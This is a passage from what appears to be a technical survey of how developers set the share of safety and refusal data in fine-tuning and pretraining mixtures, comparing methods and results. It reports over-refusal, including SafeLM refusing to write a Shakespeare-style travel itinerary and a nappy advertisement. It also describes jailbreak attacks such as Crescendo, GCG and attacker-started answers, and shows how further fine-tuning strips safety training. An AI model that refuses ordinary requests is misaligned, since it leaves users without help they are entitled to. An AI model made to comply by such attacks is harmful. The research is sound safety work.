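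The model's initial safety also made a difference. Before any task training, Mistral had an attack success rate of 65.5% on one set of harmful prompts, compared with 12.75% for Llama 3 and 9.5% for Qwen2.5. Mistral became considerably less safe even at the lower learning rate. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the earlier research used safer models and lower learning rates, in which case both findings could be correct.

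The attack success rate also depended on the fine-tuning task. After training at the higher rate without safety data, Llama 3's was 31% when the task was school mathematics and 14% when it was translation.

Adding safety data during fine-tuning can help. About 70 to 100 examples from Aegis were enough to reduce Llama 3's average attack success rate from 20.2% to 7.5%. But poorly chosen examples can do more damage than fine-tuning on the task alone, as happened with BeaverTails.

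Mou and colleagues found that a model can become safer with each of several rounds of training. They divided 15 types of jailbreak into three groups and trained Qwen2.5 on one more group in each round. The attack success rate on WildJailbreak fell from 40.1% to 32.6%, then 21.7%, and then 14.6%. Every round used only safety data, so the results do not show that the gains would last through a round of helpfulness training.

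None of these experiments gave all the models in a sweep the same further helpfulness training and then compared them again. Two mixtures that look equally safe at first could differ greatly afterwards, for example if the model learned to recognise many kinds of harm from one and only a single refusal sentence from the other. A developer who plans more training would need to test each mixture again after that training before choosing a share.

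## Setting the safety share with an estimator or an automatic search

A one-run method such as DoGE or FastMix could in principle estimate a safety share without a sweep, provided the target set includes the safe behaviour the developer wants. Neither method appears to have a published test on refusal data, so the procedure below is inferred from how such methods work, and its numbers are invented.

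### What the target set needs

The target set would need harmful prompts with safe answers, borderline prompts with helpful answers, and general text. The developer gives each part a weight and minimises the weighted sum of the losses:

L_target = (1 − q_h − q_b) L_general + q_h L_harmful + q_b L_borderline

The general text allows a source of code or mathematics to get a share even if it doesn't help with safety, and the borderline prompts count against a source that makes the model refuse too much.

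The borderline part matters because refusal training affects more than harmful prompts. Chen, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Over-refusal in Safety-aligned Large Language Models*, measured gradients in a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model. For each borderline prompt they computed one gradient for a helpful answer (g_help) and one for a refusal (g_refuse). The gradient from refusing harmful prompts (g_harmful) was more similar to g_refuse than to g_help. They describe the effect with a margin:

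margin = log p(refusal | prompt) − log p(helpful answer | prompt)

After a small training step on refusals of harmful prompts, with learning rate η, the margin on a borderline prompt changes by about:

η (g_refuse − g_help) · g_harmful

If g_harmful aligns better with g_refuse, the change is positive and the step moves the model towards refusing the borderline prompt, even when every label in the training data is correct.

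The loss on helpful answers may not show this shift. Suppose a step raises the log probability of the helpful answer by 0.1 and that of the refusal by 0.5. L_borderline falls by 0.1, which looks like an improvement, but the margin has moved 0.4 towards refusal. This could well happen, because Chen and colleagues found that g_harmful was more similar to g_help on borderline prompts than to the gradients on plainly harmless prompts. A developer could put the margin in the target set, since it has a gradient and requires only a written refusal for each borderline prompt. The margin would need a floor, because it can keep falling long after the model has stopped refusing.

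With equal weights, refusals would influence the estimate more than helpful answers to borderline prompts. The gradients of different refusals were very similar, while those of the borderline answers pointed in many directions and would partly cancel when averaged. If many gradients each have length 1 and an average dot product of c with one another, their mean has a length of about √c. With invented values of c, 0.8 for refusals and 0.1 for borderline answers, the lengths are 0.89 and 0.32, so refusals would have almost three times as much influence at the same weight.

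### How the weight determines the share

The earlier example had three sources with equal shares: an encyclopedia with gradient (0.6, 0), code with (0.3, 0) and refusals with (−0.1, 1.2). The target set consisted of factual questions with gradient (1, 0). To keep the arithmetic short, let one safety part stand for both the harmful and the borderline prompts, with gradient (0, 1) and weight q. The target gradient becomes (1 − q, q), and the gradient alignments are:

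- encyclopedia: 0.6(1 − q)
- code: 0.3(1 − q)
- refusals: −0.1(1 − q) + 1.2q = −0.1 + 1.3q

The alignment of the refusals turns positive at a q of about 8%, but DoGE's rule raises a source's share only if the source helps more than the current mixture does on average. If the shares start equal, refusals reach that point at a q of about 32%. When q is between 8% and 32%, refusals help with the target but still lose share because the encyclopedia and code help more.

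| Safety weight q | Alignment of refusals | Refusal share after one update | After ten updates with fixed gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | −0.10 | 22% | under 0.1% |
| 10% | 0.03 | 25% | 0.6% |
| 20% | 0.16 | 29% | 4% |
| 30% | 0.29 | 33% | 20% |
| 40% | 0.42 | 37% | 61% |
| 50% | 0.55 | 41% | 91% |

As before, holding the gradients fixed for ten updates exaggerates the effect. Even so, raising q from 30% to 40% triples the refusal share with the same data.

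The effect of a given q also depends on the length of the refusals' gradient. If that gradient were half as long, the refusals would need a q of about 46% instead of 32% to gain share. A developer therefore can't set q according to how important safety is relative to knowledge and trust the estimator to find the right share. With the estimator, the developer has to choose q instead of the refusal share, and q is harder to interpret. The estimator could still save work when the other sources change, because the same q would give a new share without a new sweep.

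### Estimators that choose safe examples

The closest published methods choose individual examples instead of shares. *SEAL* (Shen, Chen and colleagues, 2024) starts with a model that already has safety training and a fine-tuning dataset that may contain unsafe examples. It searches for the example weights that lead to the lowest loss on a separate set of safe answers. This is the same two-level problem as choosing a mixture, with examples in place of sources. The outer target consists entirely of safe answers, so q is 100%.

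SEAL trains two copies of the model, one on the weighted fine-tuning data and the safe answers, and the other on the weighted data alone. If an example has a loss of 2.1 under the first copy and 1.6 under the second, learning the safe answers has made it harder to fit. This suggests that the example conflicts with the safe answers, so SEAL lowers its weight. A version that uses less compute drops the second copy, on the assumption that a large model could fit all the fine-tuning data almost perfectly.

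Fine-tuning on the examples that SEAL ranked highest produced higher win rates than fine-tuning on random examples, by 8.5% for Llama 3 8B and 9.7% for Merlinite 7B. Shen and colleagues state that they select examples within one source and do not reweight whole datasets, so the results do not show that the method could set a refusal share. *Safety at One Shot*, a 2026 paper on repairing fine-tuned models, also uses a two-level formulation to select safety data, drawing its examples from 256 harmful instructions in 11 categories.

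Shi, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Safety-Preserving Medical LLM Fine-Tuning via Bilevel Data Selection*, adapted SEAL to medical questions from patients. In one test, SEAL put 42% of the total weight on 5% of the examples, which made the ranking of the rest unreliable. They added a penalty on uneven weights, like the one in FastMix, and that share fell to 13%. They used their version to select 20,000 of 25,000 candidate medical answers. After fine-tuning on these, Llama 3.1 gave safe answers to 69.3% of the prompts in a patient-safety test, compared with 64.7% for SEAL's selection and 62.9% for a random selection.

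Shi and colleagues chose the examples automatically but set the share of safety data by hand. They tried five values and tested each resulting model.

### Weighted sums and limits

That sweep shows how much the choice of objective matters. The safety data consisted of medical answers that clinicians had reviewed and answers that the selector had chosen, and the rest of the mixture was unscreened medical data. All five runs had the same number of training steps. The results for Llama 3.1 were:

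| Safety share | Medical ability score | Safe answers |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 19.9 | 38.0% |
| 25% | 20.5 | 42.7% |
| 50% | 21.3 | 55.6% |
| 75% | 20.1 | 64.2% |
| 100% | 19.8 | 74.7% |

If the developer adds the two scores with equal weights, the 100% share has the highest total by a wide margin. The 50% share scores higher only if the developer weights medical ability about 13 times as heavily as safety.

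No weighting would select the 75% share. It beats the 100% share only if the weight on medical ability is more than 35, and it beats the 50% share only if that weight is below about 7. A developer can select the 75% share by requiring at least 60% safe answers and then taking the highest medical score. Qwen3 showed the same pattern. The 75% and 100% shares differ by only 0.3 points in medical ability, and Shi and colleagues ran each setting with a single random seed, so the exact ranking could be noise. But in general, a weighted sum can miss a reasonable compromise when the extremes on either side score better in total.

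For refusal data, a developer might set limits like these:

minimise L_general, subject to attack success ≤ 2% and over-refusal ≤ 5%

A common way to handle a limit during training is to turn it back into a weight and let the algorithm adjust the weight. For attack success, with step size s, the rule would be:

λ ← max(0, λ + s × (attack success − 2%))

The algorithm then minimises L_general + λL_harmful. The weight λ rises while the model exceeds the limit and falls once the model is within it. A λ of 0.47 is equivalent to a q of 32%, because q = λ/(1 + λ). Instead of guessing q, the developer can state a tolerance that people outside the project can understand and check. The over-refusal limit would get its own weight, adjusted in the same way.

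Limits also have drawbacks. If no mixture meets both limits, both weights keep rising. Once a model meets a limit, the algorithm doesn't reward making it safer. No single λ produces a compromise like the 75% share above, so the algorithm may alternate between extremes. With only a handful of candidate mixtures, it is simpler to train a model on each, discard those that break a limit, and choose the best of the rest.

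### Attack success has no usable gradient

DoGE and FastMix need the gradient of the target, but attack success has no usable gradient because it is a count of a judge's verdicts. A tiny change in the parameters usually leaves every verdict unchanged and occasionally flips one. With 300 prompts, each flip changes the measured rate by a third of a percentage point.

Black-box methods estimate a gradient from measurements alone. Finite-difference methods change one share at a time and measure the effect, so the number of measurements grows with the number of sources. Simultaneous perturbation stochastic approximation (SPSA) changes all the shares at once in random directions. It needs fewer measurements but gives noisier estimates.

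Tan and colleagues tried both SPSA and finite differences with FastMix and report that they rarely converged, particularly on industrial data. SPSA depended heavily on its settings and was still inaccurate. Finite differences should use small changes, but scores such as accuracy hardly moved unless the changes were large.

Suppose adding one percentage point of refusal data lowers the true attack success rate from 10% to 9.5%. If the developer samples 300 answers with each mixture, the measured difference has a standard error of about 2.4 points, nearly five times the effect. Reducing the standard error to half the effect would take about 28,000 independently sampled answers per mixture.

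Tan and colleagues recommend replacing a score of this kind with a loss. For question answering, they use the loss on good answers, which they say works very well. For refusals, the equivalent is the loss on safe answers to harmful prompts. A developer could use the gradient of this loss to adjust the shares and the measured attack success rate to adjust λ. Adjusting λ requires only the rate, not its gradient. But this works only if a lower loss on safe answers means that fewer attacks succeed.

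### Refusal collapse

One reason to doubt that link is that models tend to refuse in nearly the same words. Zhang, Abdullah and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Becomes An Outlier*, collected answers from two models to 1,000 ordinary and 1,000 harmful instructions. The most common five-word opening accounted for about 1% of answers to ordinary instructions and over 20% of answers to harmful ones. Half of Llama 3's answers to harmful instructions began with "I cannot provide information".

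They then fine-tuned Llama 3 on harmful instructions mixed with ordinary ones. The harmful instructions came with a fixed refusal, a fixed sentence on an unrelated subject, or a safe answer written for each prompt. Within about 100 steps, the model reproduced either fixed sentence almost perfectly, even on harmful prompts it had not been trained on. It learned to refuse in much the same way it learned to repeat the unrelated sentence.

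Zhang and colleagues also measured the gradients in the model's output layer that different answers to the same four harmful prompts produced. In the table, a cosine of 1 means a gradient points in the same direction as the fixed refusal's gradient, and 0 means the two are perpendicular.

| Answer | Loss | Gradient length | Cosine with fixed refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed refusal | 6.74 | 58.6 | 1.00 |
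| Fixed unrelated text | 7.09 | 54.4 | 0.30 |
| Fixed refusal with an explanation | 4.30 | 26.2 | 0.23 |
| Safe answer written for the prompt | 1.23 | 7.3 | −0.05 |

Zhang and colleagues did not test a mixture estimator, but these figures suggest that one might overvalue fixed refusals. Gradient alignment is the product of the two gradients' lengths and the cosine of the angle between them. It would start at about 3,400 if the source and the target set both contained the same fixed refusal, and at about 54 if both contained answers written for the prompt. The fixed refusals would appear over 60 times as valuable, mainly because the model initially gives them such low probability.

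After 100 steps the model has learned the sentence, so the loss and gradient on the refusals are close to zero. In a proxy run of 10,000 steps, like the one Fan and colleagues used for DoGE, the refusals would look very useful for the first 1% of the run and nearly useless for the rest. Their average share would therefore depend heavily on the length of the run and would be a poor guide to how much refusal data the target model needs.

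The wording of the target answers could reverse the result. If the source contained fixed refusals and the target set had answers written for each prompt, the alignment would be about −21, so the estimator would cut the share of refusals, although both kinds of text train the model not to help with harmful requests. All these numbers come from four prompts and one layer, so they are only a rough guide.

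Further experiments in the same study show that a model can learn a refusal well and still behave unsafely. Zhang and colleagues trained three base models on 9,000 ordinary and 1,000 harmful instructions, then on another 10,000 ordinary ones. They tested the models on AdvBench, a set of harmful instructions, before and after the second stage. The safety share was 10% in every run.

| Model | Fixed refusals: harmful answers before | After | Written for the prompt: harmful answers before | After |
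|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 49.3% | 74.8% | 28.8% | 58.7% |
| Mistral, 7 billion | 23.9% | 86.5% | 10.5% | 70.1% |
| Llama 3, 8 billion | 41.9% | 79.8% | 35.1% | 60.6% |

In one run, Llama 3 learned a single fixed refusal and reproduced it almost perfectly on new prompts from the same safety dataset. In another, it trained on several stock refusals from that dataset and gave harmful answers to 42% of the AdvBench prompts. The runs differed slightly, but the gap between their results is large. A low loss on held-out refusals may show only that the model has memorised the wording for familiar kinds of prompts.

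Answers written for each prompt gave better results in all three models, before and after the further training, although every model still lost much of its safety. A developer who wants to use a loss as the target should probably write a safe answer for each prompt, and would also need to sample and judge the proxy's answers during the run.

### MOSAIC: a search over complete fine-tuning runs

*MOSAIC* (Dou and Yang, 2026) avoids gradients by training a new model for every mixture it tries. It fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on one million tokens per round, drawn from three sources: conversations in which a user seeks harmful help over several turns, borderline data, and instructions with requirements that a program can check, such as a word limit.

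After each round, the system grades the model's answers from 1 to 5 on each of the three abilities. It also groups the failures, for example by how much pressure the attacker applied. A proposal agent uses these results to set the shares for the next round, the weights of the groups within each source, and the kinds of failure to focus on. Every round starts from the original Llama model, so its results do not depend on earlier training. The five rounds took about 2.2 hours on four processors.

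| Round | Shares: safety / borderline / instructions | Safety score | Borderline score | Instruction score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | – | 2.76 | 4.67 | 3.43 |
| 0 | 50 / 30 / 20 | 3.23 | 3.64 | 3.53 |
| 1 | 40 / 40 / 20 | 3.39 | 3.80 | 3.57 |
| 2 | 35 / 45 / 20 | 4.46 | 4.33 | 3.70 |
| 3 | 35 / 45 / 20 | 3.97 | 4.30 | 3.58 |
| 4 | 35 / 45 / 20 | 4.67 | 4.41 | 3.65 |

The search tried only three sets of shares and never changed the share of instructions, so it is weak evidence that 35/45/20 is the best split.

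The last three rounds had identical shares, but their safety scores ranged from 3.97 to 4.67. Between rounds 0 and 1, ten percentage points moved from safety to borderline data, and the score changed by only 0.16. Dou and Yang attribute the later differences to the choice of examples within each source. In round 3, the agent focused on the hardest borderline cases, and all three scores fell. In round 4, it restored some simple attacks and used fewer of the most extreme borderline prompts, and the scores recovered. Dou and Yang trained only one model per round, so random variation may explain part of the difference. A search that records only the three shares would treat the last three rounds as the same mixture.

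Dou and Yang then tested the round 4 model on outside benchmarks, along with the original model and one trained on a random mixture of one million tokens. The first three rows are attack success rates, and the next four are over-refusal rates.

| Test | Original model | Random mixture | MOSAIC, round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| X-Teaming attacks | 76% | 1% | 15% |
| ActorAttack | 51% | 21.5% | 26% |
| Crescendo attacks | 91% | 17% | 63% |
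| XSTest refusals | 7.2% | 18.0% | 5.2% |
| OKTest refusals | 4.0% | 26.7% | 5.3% |
| OR-Bench refusals | 4.7% | 17.7% | 4.3% |
| PHTest refusals | 11.0% | 36.3% | 9.3% |
| Instruction following (higher is better) | 74.7 | 47.3 | 78.2 |

MOSAIC's model refused far fewer harmless prompts than the model trained on the random mixture, and it followed instructions much better. But attacks succeeded against it more often on all three tests. The largest gap was on Crescendo, in which an attacker works up to a harmful request over several turns. These attacks succeeded 63% of the time against MOSAIC's model, compared with 17% for the random-mixture model.

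Dou and Yang conclude that MOSAIC's mixture generalises better, but this depends on how much weight a developer gives each rate. If the average attack success rate and the average over-refusal rate count equally, the random mixture is slightly ahead (18.9% to 20.4%, where lower is better). Including instruction following would favour MOSAIC. Strict limits could rule out either model, since MOSAIC's would fail a requirement that every attack success rate be below 25%, and the random mixture's would fail a requirement that every over-refusal rate be below 10%.

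The Crescendo result also shows the danger of relying on the score that guided the search. MOSAIC's model scored 4.67 out of 5 for safety in the internal test, which also covered multi-turn attacks, but failed on nearly two-thirds of the Crescendo attacks.

The random mixture is a limited comparison because Dou and Yang trained on only one and do not list its shares. If they sampled uniformly from the whole pool, about 79% of the training examples would have been safety conversations, which could explain why the model refused so much. They acknowledge that they have not yet compared the agent with stronger search methods.

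### AutoMixAlign: matching a specialist on each task

Corrado, Katz-Samuels and colleagues (2025) designed *AutoMixAlign* for direct preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. The method adjusts the mixture while the final model trains, so it needs neither a proxy model nor repeated full searches.

They first train a specialist model on each dataset alone, for example one for helpfulness and one for harmlessness. Its loss shows how well a model can do when it has only that task to learn. They then train a single general model with the aim of matching every specialist:

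min over θ, max over i: average over dataset i of max(L(θ, z) − L(θᵢ, z), 0)

Here θ stands for the general model's parameters, θᵢ for those of specialist i, and z for one training example. The inner difference is an excess loss, as in DoReMi, but each dataset has its own reference model. Clipping negative values to zero keeps easy examples from offsetting hard ones in the average. For example, excess losses of −0.4 and 0.4 average to zero without clipping and to 0.2 with it.

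Corrado and colleagues derived the formula from the requirement that the general model's loss on every dataset be no higher than the specialist's, which they turned into a problem of minimizing the worst shortfall. The developer therefore does not have to choose q. But the method gives equal weight to shortfalls in harmlessness and helpfulness, so a developer who cares more about one has no direct way to specify that preference.

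One version samples all the datasets equally and gives more weight to the losses on datasets where the model is furthest behind. The other samples more examples from those datasets. Training the specialists roughly doubles the number of training steps compared with an ordinary run.

Corrado and colleagues tested both versions on a 7-billion-parameter Zephyr model, using UltraFeedback for helpfulness and SafeRLHF for harmlessness. Of the three benchmarks, IFEval measures instruction following, AlpacaEval measures the quality of general answers, and ToxiGen, the only harmlessness test, covers toxic language and hate speech. Higher scores are better on all three.

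| Training | IFEval | AlpacaEval | ToxiGen |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.3 | 8.6 | 51.6 |
| Helpfulness specialist | 42.5 | 17.6 | 36.1 |
| Harmlessness specialist | 29.0 | 6.7 | 100.0 |
| Both datasets pooled | 41.2 | 6.9 | 99.99 |
| Both sampled equally | 44.2 | 15.5 | 99.93 |
| AutoMixAlign, weighting | 44.6 | 16.2 | 99.74 |
| AutoMixAlign, sampling | 44.6 | 16.9 | 99.99 |

AutoMixAlign was clearly better than pooling the data, which left the AlpacaEval score below where it started. The better version of AutoMixAlign beat equal sampling by only 0.6 points on average, so a developer with two datasets could get nearly the same result by drawing half of the mixture from each.

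AutoMixAlign's benefit was larger in an experiment that combined different helpfulness data with coding data and SafeRLHF. Equal sampling cut the score on one coding test from 49.9 to 27.7, while both versions of AutoMixAlign raised it. The weighting version had the best average over all the tests, at 54.4, compared with 53.2 for the sampling version and 51.0 for pooling. A developer choosing by the average would therefore have picked the weighting version, even though about 4% of its answers on ToxiGen were toxic (a score of 95.9), compared with 0.2% for the sampling version (99.8).

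Every mixture with SafeRLHF scored above 95 on ToxiGen, so the scores are little help in deciding how much harmlessness data a model needs. ToxiGen also doesn't measure whether a model helps with dangerous requests or refuses harmless ones, so these results don't show whether AutoMixAlign balances those two errors well.

Corrado and colleagues compared loss weights with sampling shares, using one SafeRLHF dataset of 10,000 examples and ten small coding datasets. The weighting version sampled all eleven datasets equally, so it trained on only about 1,100 SafeRLHF examples in a run, however large their weight became. Its harmlessness score peaked at about 90%, while the sampling version's quickly approached 100%. FastMix's proxy also samples every source equally. With many sources, it could train on too few safety examples to learn from them, and the developer might wrongly conclude that the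 data has little value.

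## Experiments that add safety and refusal data to pretraining

Further training can weaken the safety behavior a model learned in fine-tuning, so several groups have changed the pretraining text instead. They have used four methods, often in combination, and each affects the mixture differently.

- Removing harmful text sets its share to zero. If 5% of a corpus is harmful and the training budget stays the same, the share of every other source grows by about a twentieth.
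- Rewriting harmful documents into harmless ones hardly changes the share of text on each subject.
- Refusals and moral explanations are new sources, so they take some of the mixture from everything else.
- Tagging keeps the harmful text and its share but inserts a special token that marks it as unsafe. If tags fill 5% of the positions, a document of 1,000 tokens contains about 50 of them.

### How Safety Pretraining scores and converts web text

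Maini and colleagues used all four. They first had GPT-4o-mini score a sample of web pages for harm. Mild swearing gets 1, and amateur medical or financial advice gets 2. Stereotypes and non-graphic sexual content get 3. Slurs, encouragement of self-harm and detailed references to crime get 4. Hate speech, violent threats and instructions for illegal acts get 5. Each page gets the highest score that applies to any part of it.

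Scoring the whole corpus with GPT-4o-mini would have been too expensive, so two cheaper classifiers scored it instead. One was a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model given the same written scale, and the other was a small text classifier fine-tuned on scored examples. Each page got the higher of the two scores, so a harmful page was missed only if both classifiers scored it too low, but a mistake by either one was enough to label a harmless page harmful.

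Such mistakes were common among the models they tried. A small Qwen model gave a page of Christmas worksheets for kindergarten a 3 for "illegal activity", and a Llama model gave an article about robotic sunglasses a 4 because it mentioned radiation from the sun. Neither model was in the final pair, but that pair also scored many pages too high when they deserved 0.

Pages that scored 0 stayed as they were, and Llama 3.1 8B rewrote those that scored 1 to 3. The first rewriting prompts produced bland summaries that left out important facts. A prompt for a script that a teacher could read aloud, in which every sentence had to be safe even out of context, worked better. For example, a page about a postcard of a 1920 lynching became a conversation in which a parent explains to a child what happened and why it was wrong.

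The refusal dialogues made from pages that scored 4 or 5 form a dataset called RefuseWeb. Each request contains the harmful elements of a page, in areas such as hacking, fraud, harassment and privacy. The requests therefore cover whatever harmful subjects appear on the web, probably a wider range than a team would think of by itself. But if the classifiers wrongly give a harmless page a 4, the page may become an example of refusing a harmless request. The educational articles based on these dialogues form a second dataset, Moral Education.

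### Amounts and results

The resulting model, SafeLM, has 1.7 billion parameters and trained on about 600 billion tokens of educational web pages, code, mathematics, synthetic textbooks and the safety data. The rewrites contain about 100 billion tokens, which would be 17% of the mixture if each rewrite appeared once in training. Maini and colleagues do not report token counts for RefuseWeb or Moral Education, so anyone who wants to reproduce the mixture can't calculate the share of refusals.

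All the models in the study then had the same fine-tuning, which included about 10% refusal data. The study therefore compares ordinary safety training with and without safer pretraining.

Before fine-tuning, the standard model completed 44% of a set of harmful prompts and the safety-pretrained model completed 11%. After a first round of fine-tuning, the attack success rate was close to zero for all models. Maini and colleagues then fine-tuned the models again on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems with no safety content. The attack success rate rose to 38.8% for the standard model and 8.4% for the best safety-pretrained model. A developer who tested the models only after the first round would have concluded that the pretraining data made almost no difference.

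They also added the ingredients one at a time, so each row of the table from the third onwards includes everything in the row above it.

| Pretraining data | Attack success after mathematics fine-tuning |
|---|---|
| Web text with all scores | 38.8% |
| Only text that scored 0 | 43.8% |
| Plus rewrites of text that scored 1 to 3 | 33.6% |
| Plus refusals | 25.1% |
| Plus moral education articles | 20.0% |
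| Plus tags, with a decoding method that uses them | 8.4% |

Removing harmful text without replacing it made the model slightly less safe. Maini and colleagues suggest that a model that has never seen harmful text doesn't learn how to respond to it. The difference is only five percentage points, so other experiments need to confirm it.

The rewrites lowered attack success by 10.2 points, the refusals by 8.5 and the moral education articles by 5.1, so the table does not support the paper's claim that moral education produced the largest gain. The order of the steps may also matter, because if the moral education articles had been added before the refusals, some of the improvement attributed to the refusals might have been attributed to the articles.

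The last row changes the decoding method as well as the training data. The method, SafeBeam, keeps several continuations of the answer at each step, estimates how likely each is to lead to the tag, discards the half most likely to lead to it, and chooses among the rest. The drop from 20.0% to 8.4% therefore comes from the tags and SafeBeam together, and a user who downloads the model and samples from it normally will not get the full benefit.

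Adding the tags only in fine-tuning was much less effective, and attacks succeeded about 30% of the time after the mathematics training. Maini and colleagues tried inserting tags at 3%, 5% and 10% of positions in pretraining, and 5% worked best.

Korbak and colleagues (2023) had earlier pretrained models on text labelled with scores for human preferences, so that the labels could later steer the models towards preferred text. Maini and colleagues cite this work as evidence that labels in pretraining can reduce toxicity more than fine-tuning does, though the models had only about 100 million parameters.

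The safety data had little effect on general ability. The average score on nine standard benchmarks was 42.8% with the original web text and 42.9% with rewrites, refusals and moral education. The score on GSM8K fell from 7.0% to 4.7%, but both scores are so low that the difference may not be meaningful.

### When to introduce the safety data

A developer also has to decide when in pretraining to introduce the safety data. Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026) tested this in *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, using the same datasets and model size with a budget of 600 billion tokens. They introduced the safety data at the start, after 20% of the tokens, after 60%, or never. Until then, each model trained only on text that the classifiers labeled safe.

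Changing when safety data is introduced also changes how much of it the model is trained on. If the mixture stays constant after that point, a model that starts getting safety data 60% of the way through pretraining is trained on only 40% as much of it as a model that gets it from the beginning. The experiment is therefore partly a test of different amounts of safety data, although Sam and colleagues designed it to study timing.

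With ordinary sampling, the models that started at 20% or 60% were the safest before fine-tuning, and the model with only safe text was the least safe. The pattern was similar after instruction tuning. After further training on mathematics, the model that started at 20% did best. More safety tokens did not consistently make a model safer. Sam and colleagues take this as evidence that timing matters independently of the amount.

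With SafeBeam, the safest model in most tests was instead the one that had seen tags from the beginning. This makes sense because SafeBeam relies on the model to predict the tag, and that model had trained with tags the longest. Simple classifiers could also separate safe from harmful text more accurately using that model's internal activity. But when attackers searched automatically for adversarial text to add to the prompt, the models with later starts (20% and 60%) were more robust with SafeBeam. With ordinary sampling, the start date made no noticeable difference to robustness against these attacks.

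Sam and colleagues hypothesize that a later start works better because a model needs a general grasp of language before it can learn much from safety data, but they did not test this. Their error bands reflect repeated sampling of answers, not repeated pretraining, so they don't show how much results would differ between two runs that introduce safety data at the same point.

The model trained only on safe text did poorly, which agrees with the earlier ablation. But the two papers share most of their authors and use the same data and classifiers, so they are not independent confirmation that removing unsafe text on its own is harmful.

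### Safety reflections throughout the corpus

In *Beyond Safe Data*, Li, Tang and colleagues (2026) kept the web text and inserted short safety judgments, which they call reflections. They split each document into passages of up to 100 words and labeled each one with a small safety classifier. They followed each safe passage with a reflection containing the word "Safe", and each unsafe passage with a reflection naming the type of harm and then the end-of-document token.

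Unlike SafeLM's tags, which sit at random positions in harmful text, these notes appear after both safe and unsafe passages, and each evaluates the passage just before it. A model that has learned this pattern can evaluate its own answer as it generates it and stop if the last passage was unsafe, without a special decoding method.

Jinhan Li and colleagues pretrained models with 1.7 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens of educational web pages. In a second version, each reflection also included a hint of up to about 15 words describing how the next passage follows from the last. Before any fine-tuning, they tested the models on the harmful completion prompts that Maini's team had published.

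| Pretraining text | Attack success before fine-tuning |
|---|---|
| Ordinary | 9.89% |
| With safety reflections | 2.92% |
| With reflections and hints | 1.01% |

The baseline of 9.89% cannot be meaningfully compared with the 11% that Maini and colleagues report for their safety-pretrained model, because the two studies' baselines were trained on different text and may have been scored by different judges. The lower figure therefore does not show that ordinary pretraining is safer than their method.

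The next experiment uses two attacks to test whether the benefit lasts through fine-tuning. In one, the attacker writes the first 20 characters of a harmful answer and lets the model continue. In the other, called GCG, a program searches for text that makes the model comply when added to the end of the prompt. The table shows how often GPT-5.4-mini, used as a judge, classified the model's response as compliant.

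| Reflections added in | Answer started by attacker | GCG, DirectHarm4 prompts | GCG, AdvBench prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither stage | 64.2% | 21.2% | 35.7% |
| Pretraining only | 65.5% | 22.4% | 60.2% |
| Fine-tuning only | 17.7% | 4.9% | 7.4% |
| Both stages | 7.5% | 2.9% | 1.6% |

Adding reflections only to pretraining cut attack success by more than two-thirds in the base model, but gave no protection after ordinary fine-tuning. Most of the improvement came from adding reflections to the fine-tuning data. Also including them in pretraining reduced the remaining attack success by roughly half or more, depending on the attack. This also raised the proportion of unsafe answers that the model correctly identified, from 80% to 91%.

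Jinhan Li and colleagues next tested whether further training would remove the protection. Attack success stayed near zero after they fine-tuned the model on mathematics and was 7% after they fine-tuned it on harmful answers. But these tests assumed that a company controls the model and can mix about 30 of its own safety examples into a customer's data and make every answer begin with a reflection. Without these two safeguards, attack success was 20.75% after mathematics and 79.5% after harmful data. Someone who downloads the model's parameters could therefore remove most of its protection.

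### Over-refusal in SafeLM

Maini and colleagues tested their models on 300 harmless prompts about sensitive subjects and found that safety pretraining did not make the models less helpful, although they mention a modest downside elsewhere in the paper. Jinhan Li and colleagues tested the released SafeLM model on ordinary requests and were more critical.

| Model | Helpful answers to ordinary requests | Instruction following (strict) |
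|---|---|---|
| Standard pretraining | 93.7% | 27.4% |
| SafeLM | 88.7% | 13.1% |
| Safety reflections | 96.0% | 28.1% |

SafeLM refused to write a Shakespeare-style itinerary for a trip to Japan, on the grounds that the style was not culturally appropriate. It also refused to help with an advertisement for nappies because the product was for children. These requests are much more ordinary than the borderline prompts that researchers normally use to measure over-refusal.

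The comparison does not show that SafeLM's pretraining data caused these refusals, because SafeLM also had different fine-tuning data from the other two models, which could explain some of the gap in instruction following. Sam and colleagues provide better evidence because they gave all their models the same fine-tuning. With ordinary sampling, models that received the safety data early complied with slightly more harmless requests than those that received it late or not at all. With SafeBeam, the models that received it early refused slightly more. The excessive refusals therefore probably come partly from the fine-tuning data or the decoding method, and a developer should check both before reducing the share of refusals in pretraining.

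### The case for keeping some harmful text

Keeping harmful text in pretraining data may help a model recognise harm. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested this in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* by adding posts from 4chan, a forum known for abusive language, to a fixed amount of clean web text. They trained versions of the 1-billion-parameter Olmo model on mixtures containing 0% to 25% 4chan data, in steps of 5 percentage points. They did two runs for each mixture, using between 20 and 26 billion tokens per run.

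The argument for adding such text starts with how a model stores concepts. Each concept corresponds roughly to a direction in the model's hidden states. A model has more concepts than dimensions, so the directions have to overlap. Kenneth Li and colleagues measure the overlap of concept i as:

entanglement of i = the largest |vᵢ · vⱼ| over all other concepts j

Each v is a vector of length 1. Suppose the direction for toxicity has a dot product of 0.8 with the direction for some harmless subject. Moving the hidden state one unit away from toxicity then also moves it 0.8 units along the harmless subject's direction, which damages unrelated abilities. With a dot product of 0.2, the same correction does much less damage.

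In a toy model with 12 features in four dimensions, a feature that was rare in the training data overlapped more with the others, and adding more data for it reduced the overlap. The full-size experiment was consistent with this. Simple classifiers detected toxicity from the hidden states more accurately in the model trained with 25% 4chan text than in the one trained with none, although the average gain was only about one percentage point.

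The researchers then tried to make the models less toxic. One method, steering, shifts the hidden states away from toxicity as the model generates text. The table compares the clean mixture with the one containing 10% 4chan text. Toxicity is scored from 0 to 100 on two sets of prompts, and the last column gives the loss on ordinary text. Lower is better for every number.

| 4chan share | Method | Toxicity, ToxiGen | Toxicity, RealToxicityPrompts | Loss |
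|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | None | 41.4 | 31.2 | 2.60 |
| 10% | None | 49.5 | 46.1 | 2.62 |
| 0% | Weak steering | 36.3 | 24.8 | 2.63 |
| 10% | Weak steering | 16.3 | 20.1 | 2.65 |
| 0% | Strong steering | 19.8 | 13.3 | 2.88 |
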